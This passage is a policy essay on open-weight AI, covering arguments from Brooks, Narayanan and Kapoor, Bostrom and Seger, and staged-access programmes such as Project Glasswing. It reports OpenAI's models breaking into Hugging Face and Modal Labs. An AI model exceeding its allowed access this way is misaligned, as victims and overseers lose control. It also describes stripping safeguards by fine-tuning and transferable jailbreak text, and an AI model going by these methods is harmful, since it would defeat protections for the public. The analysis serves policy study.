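Even some people who fear an AI takeover find this argument persuasive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the choice as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights will last, but thinks "we owe them the chance to try" because the benefits could be large.

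Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where there is fairly confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This rule is sensible for products that a regulator can recall, but published weights cannot be recalled, so the evidence may arrive too late. If necessary, Brooks would let governments require outside testing before release, with the developer sharing the results and recording its reasons for going ahead. That helps only as far as the tests can reveal what people will later do with a model. In 2025 he also wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", a claim that is hard to maintain for hacking after OpenAI's models found and exploited previously unknown flaws during the break-in.

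### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as normal technology*, the 2025 essay that predicts people will stay in control of AI, also contains perhaps the most careful argument for open weights. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build models or banning open weights.

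Their objection is partly practical. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever more intrusive rules to keep them scarce. If the weights leak or a rival country catches up, a society that relied on scarcity has few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, through measures that work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or a textbook. For example, governments could help hospitals find security flaws and control the materials needed to make a biological weapon.

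*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions can keep an AI capability scarce for a few months at most. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to track. AI has no such bottleneck. The paper compares restrictions on AI with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The government eventually gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

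A few months may still help if defenders use the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, saying that testing before release could help defenders prepare. They also admit that the US government has been poor at building resilience, because that takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. This weakens the case for releasing strong models now. Resilience may be the better defence in the long run, but anyone who publishes weights now is relying on it before it has been built.

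*AI as normal technology* (2025) puts open releases in a separate group of measures that would help if AI is an ordinary technology, as the essay argues, but "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, though a government could change course only for future models.

### How far the open-source comparison holds

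Howard and the letter's signatories both draw on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components. The foundation, which signed the letter, says people came to depend on this software because they could inspect it.

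Suppose a programmer notices that a web server crashes whenever it receives a very long address. She can find the faulty line, see why it fails and send a fix to the project's maintainers. They check it and add it to the next version, and everyone who installs that version gets the fix.

Weights are much harder to repair in this way. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, and nobody can read through them to find the one responsible for a bad habit. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only guess, because most developers don't publish the data. Without the data, outsiders also can't send the developer a correction and be confident of its effects. They can fine-tune their own copy, but they may have to repeat the work when the next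 version comes out.

A further problem is that old copies of an open-weight model can stay in use after someone finds a flaw. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot reliably recall.

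This difference matters even though people also keep using outdated software, sometimes for decades. Someone with an outdated web server has a reason to update because its flaws usually put them in danger, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware has a reason to keep the version that will write it. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person can strip a model's safeguards for less than $200, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove them.

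The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Thousands of outsiders can test an open model and publish what they find, so every developer can learn from it. This is very useful when users want the flaw gone. A company whose hiring tool turns out to be biased, for example, will probably switch to a better model. It is much less useful when the flaw is that the model will help someone make a weapon, because that person has no reason to switch.

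One possible remedy is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Several teams have done this with text about dangerous biology, and the resulting models know much less about it. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. It is also unclear whether filtering could make a model worse at attacking computers without making it worse at protecting them, because both tasks require much of the same knowledge.

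### Who would pay for free models?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised an economic objection on 17 July 2026, a week before OpenAI signed the letter. In a post reprinted by the blogger onusoz (2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down by discouraging investment. If anyone can run a free copy, the developer may not earn back what it spent on training, and investors will stop paying for new models. Ball thinks one probable outcome is "full AI communism", in which the state supplies AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that supporters of open weights always concede this to him eventually, and that some lobbied him when he was in government for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

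Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that "a commodity is not communism". Companies have paid for most of the work on Linux because they make money from products that depend on it, and the same could happen with AI. Thompson, writing in Stratechery, adds that running a model costs money even when the weights are free. If several companies sell equally good answers at the same price, those with the lowest running costs still make a profit. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them.

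These replies make a complete collapse of private investment look unlikely. The comparison with Linux is limited, though, because Linux grew through many small contributions, while somebody has to pay for an entire training run before there is a model to share. Chinese companies now pay for the strongest open models, and Xi Jinping publicly endorsed open-source AI in the week K3 came out. Nvidia also publishes models because they help it sell chips. Brooks concedes that companies with other sources of income may share their best models only for a time.

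Some supporters do want the state to pay. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models need public infrastructure because most people lack the computing power to run them. The letter's request for government help with computing power and training data is a milder version of what Ball complained about. But a government can fund some models without becoming the only supplier, much as public libraries exist alongside bookshops. If it published the weights, citizens could run the models without asking permission, but if it only offered a hosted service, it would have the kind of control that Howard fears.

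Lambert agrees with Ball that open models reduce the profits of the leading companies and so slow progress at the frontier, but he thinks this is good for society because it leaves more time to solve the hard problems. He also wants the best models to stay closed for several months before open models match them. He writes that publishing the weights of a model far ahead of all others "poses serious risks".

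## The case for holding back until safety is shown

Lambert would keep the best models closed for several months before open ones match them. Many people who work on AI safety would instead make the wait depend on evidence. They think a developer should release a very powerful model only once there is good reason to think it is safe, and some would apply the same condition to building it.

People can favour holding AI back until it is shown to be safe without opposing open weights. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that supporters of open weights sometimes suspect safety advocates of organising against them, but that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" and he knows of none that has made the issue central to its campaigning. The arguments for holding back also lead to different policies, since some concern who should be able to use a model and others concern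 whether anyone should train it yet.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Altman's case for wide access depends on society being able to repair the damage. The most direct objection is that some harms would leave nobody able to repair them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He hypothesises that the urn also contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it and that people can't un-invent.

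Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a weapon. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later people would have blown up cities for money, for revenge, or just to see what would happen.

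Bostrom thinks three features of today's world would make such a technology fatal. States can't reliably stop every individual from committing a crime. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Under these conditions, disaster will happen eventually. If the chance that somebody succeeds were 1% each year, the chance of at least one success in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If wide access raised the yearly chance to 10%, the chance of at least one success would reach 65% in ten years.

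The more damage a single use of a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still count as a black ball. Bostrom imagines a task that would take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one crude nuclear bomb, most cities survive and civilisation probably continues. But if the result is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, one successful group could cause that many deaths, and he would expect a group to succeed within a few years. This is why safety advocates worry much more about engineered diseases than about fraud, though fraud is far more common.

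Bostrom also argues that modest precautions would achieve little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon to destroy civilisation if they had it, but nobody knows whether success would take one of them, a hundred or all 10,000. There are about 13 doublings between 1 and 10,000. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of these, halving the number of attackers removes only about one thirteenth of the risk. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% to 10%. Cutting the number of users from a billion to a thousand would reduce the risk much more, because it amounts to about 20 halvings. His reasoning therefore supports strict vetting over slightly better moderation of a model that everyone can use, at least while the people left out have no other way to get such a model.

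But Bostrom regards restricting access to a dangerous idea as a stopgap at best, because other people will rediscover it. The general solution, in his view, would be policing good enough to stop almost every attempt at misuse before it succeeds, along with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output. If a country refused to join because it valued privacy, other states would have grounds to object. Such a system would take years to build, but warning of a threat might come only days ahead, so people might have to build it before they knew they needed it.

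This is very close to the tyranny that supporters of wide access want to prevent. Bostrom admits that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by the wrong people might permanently end political progress. He doesn't say whether the system would be worth having overall. He also calls his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

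Supporters of wide access can also reply that an AI model is not itself a weapon. Someone making a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, and governments can control those, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Bostrom agrees that such controls work well against some threats. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not just anyone could buy a machine to make it. This reply is good as long as the materials stay scarce and the controls are in place before the model is available.

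Some "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that would by default destroy civilisation, would be dangerous even if only a few actors had them. One of his examples is a change in weapons technology that lets a state escape retaliation by attacking first. Limiting public access to AI would not reduce that danger. His argument establishes that a small yearly risk of irreparable harm can outweigh large benefits, but whether a particular AI model creates such a risk depends on what the model can do.

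### What happens to safeguards after release

Developers usually respond to dangerous abilities by adding safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed argument that safeguards are not enough when a model's weights are public. They accepted that open-source release had so far done more good than harm, but expected this to change for some models that developers would soon build. They recommended against publishing the weights of those models, "at least initially". Publication might become safe later, as society became more resilient and safeguards improved.

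Supporters of holding back argue that a release can't be undone and that safeguards are easy to remove. A developer that tests its model with the safeguards on therefore doesn't learn much about the versions people will use. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used two open models to find text that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same text worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

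Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that the problem gets worse as fine-tuning gets easier. One technique had cut the number of weights to be trained by a factor of about 10,000, and a later one cut the memory required 15-fold. The paper considers small groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. Easier fine-tuning could make an attack less difficult, so more of these groups would find it worth trying. It could also help the police and other defenders. Chan and colleagues thought attackers would gain more on balance, but they said they were very uncertain and that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks.

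The prediction about safeguards has held up well, since thousands of altered models are already online. Developers still have no shared standard for deciding when to publish a model, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* In September 2026 Anthropic released a report arguing that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026). Removing safeguards only matters if the underlying model can do something dangerous.

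Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions keep an ability scarce for a few months at most. Seger and colleagues partly concede this. They expected frequent leaks, because a model's weights usually fitted into a file of less than 256 gigabytes that people could share without leaving a trace. Other developers may also catch up. According to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

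Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise China will supply the open models that everybody uses. That seems sensible, but a safer open model needs protections that survive fine-tuning, and the usual ones don't. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data may help, but results so far are mixed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which developers could share more capable models after showing that they were safe, and would hold back any that posed a credible threat of misuse.

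### Sharing the benefits without the tool

People can often benefit from a dangerous tool without having it. In the drug-discovery example, everyone gets the medicines but only a few designated users run the system. The danger is real, since an experiment cited by Seger and colleagues showed that ordinary AI tools from the pharmaceutical industry could help design chemical weapons. Under Bostrom's similar proposal for DNA, customers would get the DNA they ordered, but the companies would keep the machines and could refuse suspicious orders.

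Medicine is an unusually easy case, because patients can take a drug without using the software that found it. But an AI tutor or translator helps only the people who can use it. Hosted access is often enough for these tools, because a student doesn't need the model's weights. Seger and colleagues accept, however, that publishing weights is particularly good for finding new uses and for fitting a model into other products. Chan and colleagues give the example of minority languages. A large developer is unlikely to make a separate version for each of several hundred languages, but volunteers who have the weights can adapt the model to their own language.

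Safety research is another partial exception. Seger and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers deeper access through a special interface, hiring outside testers, and paying members of the public who report new problems. OpenAI tried the last of these with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. The testers may have been thorough, or outsiders may be limited in what they can find without the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need nearly full access to it.

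Supporters of wide access mainly reply that somebody has to choose the designated users. A company with more applicants than it can handle may favour people it knows, or research that helps its business. Even researchers whom the company leaves alone may have only what Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions", meaning they do good work but only on the questions their access allows. Seger and colleagues suggest letting a body that represents several groups decide who gets access. The medicines would also have to be affordable, and a company with the only tool for discovering them could charge a great deal.

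Restricting access therefore means trusting gatekeepers instead of every user. That seems a good exchange for software that can design nerve agents, but a bad one for an ordinary programming assistant. Seger and colleagues also doubt that publishing a model's weights takes much control away from large developers. Outsiders improve the model without pay, and the developer can then use those improvements in its own products and hire the people who made them.

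### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many safety advocates fear that the most advanced AI systems won't do what their users want, which would make the question of how widely to share them less important. If nobody can reliably control such a system, giving it to a billion people does not give them control and only creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. Altman wants nobody to have the "ring of power", but sharing that power helps only if the people who receive it can control the AI.

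Naam answers that many AI systems would keep one another in check. This might work if they went wrong in different ways and enough of them stayed on people's side. It would not work well if most were copies of a few models with the same faults, or if the systems cooperated against people.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gave this fear a concrete example. The models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Their one request was for the US government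 to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

More than 1,100 people signed the open letter on the first day, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Most employees did not sign. A rough early count, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. About half of the signatories worked at Anthropic.

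The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". This modest request allowed people with quite different views to sign. Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

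The signatories turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Bostrom illustrates this problem with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists who built it, realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. But suppose the calculations had left a 1% chance of such a fire, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The scientists would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. AI companies say that competition puts them under similar pressure.

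Governments may also be too slow. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the writers urge the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately and to let third parties verify it. Competition law could make this difficult because it restricts agreements between rivals. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned antitrust as one of the obstacles.

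Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected on the day the statement came out. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation is the more dangerous course, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Other critics thought companies losing their lead wanted to change the rules. There are also large economic interests on the other side. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

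Zuckerberg's objection is serious against any single authority that could halt AI training whenever it liked. It is weaker against the statement itself, which leaves open who would control the pace. For example, rival governments could use tools that check how much computing power each country is using to help enforce a treaty on one another, without any of them being in charge.

### Stopping development altogether

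Some safety advocates think the statement's demands are far too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. In comments that thezvi reprints, he writes that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would close immediately. He also thinks human security measures would be useless against machines that had begun to improve themselves in earnest.

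In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause on advanced general-purpose AI. Some supporters of the technology also take this side. One, who favours widespread automation, explained on the blog Continuations that they decided to sign a petition only after AI's capabilities had moved far beyond what anyone was prepared for.

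In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the pseudonymous writer danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, calls for an end to frontier development but says that this does not require a ban on open weights. The greatest danger, danielms argues, is that AI inside the leading companies will start to build ever more powerful AI. Current open-weight models are not capable enough to do this, and most people who download them lack the computing power to try.

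The Hugging Face break-in suggests that worries about loss of control give us more reason to limit what companies build and test than to limit who can use their finished products. Somebody could accept everything Soares says and still want today's models to be freely available to everyone. But any halt would eventually have to cover open-weight developers too. If only the leading companies stopped, the others might catch up within months.

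Supporters of wide access can reply that enforcing a halt would itself require a powerful authority, which might be hard to dismantle. This reply is stronger the more organisations the authority would have to watch. Inspecting a few dozen enormous data centres would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags, but as training gets cheaper, the inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller projects.

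### Amodei's position and the charge of self-interest

On 27 July 2026, the day before "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei denied accusations that the company wanted to ban open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed stopping US businesses from using Chinese models. He argued that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to attack others with AI are not usually legitimate US businesses.

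Like Altman, Amodei worries most about concentrated power, particularly that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the model's weights, and the worst model might be one that only the army and secret police ever see. He would therefore stop sales of advanced chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

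Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to deal with misuse and alignment problems. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the testing would have to be global, and that China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. He suspects that attackers will have the advantage over defenders in biology, but he wants tests to settle such questions, including whether open models are riskier than closed ones.

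The same test could still give different results for equally capable open and closed models. A hosted model might pass because its safeguards work, but testers of an open model would have to consider what it could do after somebody removed its safeguards, as Seger and colleagues recommend. Above a certain level of ability, perhaps no open model would pass. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods that might make open models safer. If that research doesn't succeed, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on the strongest open-weight models, though the ban would at least be based on evidence about each model, which its developer could dispute.

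Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that closed-model companies benefit when governments look more closely at open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese models would protect US companies, "but that has never been my goal".

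Anthropic's recommendations are better evidence of Amodei's motives than his own statements about them, but the evidence is mixed. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models goes against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. But limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and a rich company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one can.

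The people who developed these arguments are also much harder to accuse of self-interest. Bostrom was a university philosopher, and Seger's co-authors mostly worked at universities and research institutes. They had no frontier model to sell, and they published their main arguments years before Kimi K3 threatened anyone's profits.

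## The case for widening access in stages

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can still let some people use it. Supporters of staged access want the model to go first to people who can make it less dangerous for everyone else, and to the public once that work is well under way. For example, a new model might be able to find security flaws in the software that hospitals use. If the company that writes the software gets the model in April and criminals get something similar in December, the company has eight months to fix the flaws the model finds, a head start it would not have if both got the model in April.

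Under this plan, supporters of wide access have to accept a delay, and safety advocates have to accept that the delay will end.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the limited time in which we know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but they can't do it yet.

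Toner's argument starts, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, from falling costs. Although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Controls meant to stop novices from using AI to attack the power grid would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

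She therefore disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She also disagrees with supporters of open weights who point out that this would fail but don't say how to deal with the attacks that would still come.

The buffer is the time between when people can see an ability coming and when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, which delays wide availability, and by testing for dangerous abilities before they fully arrive, which gives earlier warning. For example, if testers saw an ability coming six months before the first model had it, and open-weight models caught up six months after that model, defenders would have a year.

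Much of what Toner would do with the time doesn't involve AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged work on reducing the harm from AI once it spreads, alongside efforts to control the spread. Like Toner, Bostrom regards restriction as a stopgap, but he would use the time to build surveillance, whereas she would use it to make attacks less damaging.

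She admits that the buffer may be too short. Somebody might discover a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have a lot of experience adapting to new tools that criminals use but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves. So the buffer is a reason to widen access to a model in stages, but it doesn't show whether a company should build the model.

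### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company still needed better safeguards against misuse, and that defenders had to start immediately because other developers would soon have similar models.

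Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations that many people depend on is sensible if places are scarce, because one repair to widely used software protects everybody who installs it.

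Anthropic also predicted in June that many other companies would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the buffer ends between December 2026 and June 2027.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for so much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

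### Did defenders use the time?

Outsiders can check more of the work on open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found there. For each new flaw, it publishes a code computed from the full description. Attackers can learn nothing from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the code. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

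| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that software maintainers have received reports of | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Reporting is also a bottleneck, since Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. More than 3,000 of the reports went out without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked for them that way.

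Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data about software flaws, thinks the results are much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than two months earlier, while the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. That wider total was 421 in September, when Garrity looked at it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers therefore patched about 200 more flaws in those two months, which is slow but much better than 15.

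Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats one of Anthropic's own, so the jump suggests poor record-keeping more than discoveries by other people. Garrity's September count supports his worry better, because it includes 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

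His criticism of the quality of the reports is harder to answer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, spent hours with colleagues checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos and was left with one minor flaw. Every exaggerated report takes time from the people who write the patches, and by May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

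VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued software flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this shows that the danger was exaggerated. But we would see roughly the same number if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so it is weak evidence either way.

By Anthropic's own figures, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that was already public. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. A stronger model therefore gives limited help to defenders who don't have enough people to fix the flaws it finds. But that would hardly have justified releasing Mythos to everyone in April,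 when attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before anybody had patched them.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI designed its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, around users rather than organisations. The programme began in February 2026, and a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In pointed contrast to Anthropic, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) denies that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

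OpenAI considers applicants' verified identities alongside other signals of trust, such as evidence of what they intend to do. Ordinary users keep the standard model. Verified users get fewer refusals when they ask about security, and those who accept further checks can apply for a model trained for security work. In April that model was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine a program for malware without its source code. OpenAI wants to automate the checks over time, using objective criteria, so that its staff don't have to judge each case. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

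OpenAI's checks can open access to far more defenders than a list of partners can, but they are weaker, because a criminal with a clean record might pass them. They probably help most by letting OpenAI know who its users are and cut off anyone who misuses the model. To detect misuse, OpenAI has to see what users are doing, so it may limit access for customers who don't let it keep records.

OpenAI may not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, but it still does so for its most dangerous models. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that when the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November, OpenAI again began with a small number of approved customers.

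### One model in two forms

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, releasing Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. As late as 2 June, it said it had yet to develop the "highly robust safeguards" it needed.

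One explanation is that Anthropic settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Fable 5 blocked security work that could serve either attack or defence, so legitimate users lost access to that help along with criminals. This is a reasonable compromise, but competition may also have hurried the decision, and outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word.

Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone who pays, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is limited to approved organisations and individuals. Both use the same underlying model and have the same price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They differ in their safeguards. When a Fable user's request appears to involve hacking or dangerous biology, a less capable model usually answers instead.

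This allows Anthropic to stage access by subject. A programmer or an accountant can use the new model immediately, and only people who work in the dangerous fields have to apply. Everybody else seems to lose little. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The arrangement's weakness is that anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards effectively has Mythos.

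Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | What they can do | Maximum users | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, confirm flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attack systems, with the owner's permission, to test them | 75 | Two weeks or more |
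| Specialized Access | Organisations | Run such tests on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | No target; the US government takes part in the review |

Members of Glasswing move to the top level. At the bottom level, a volunteer who maintains open-source software can get access to Mythos after showing a passport and perhaps taking a selfie. OpenAI proposed something close to this in April.

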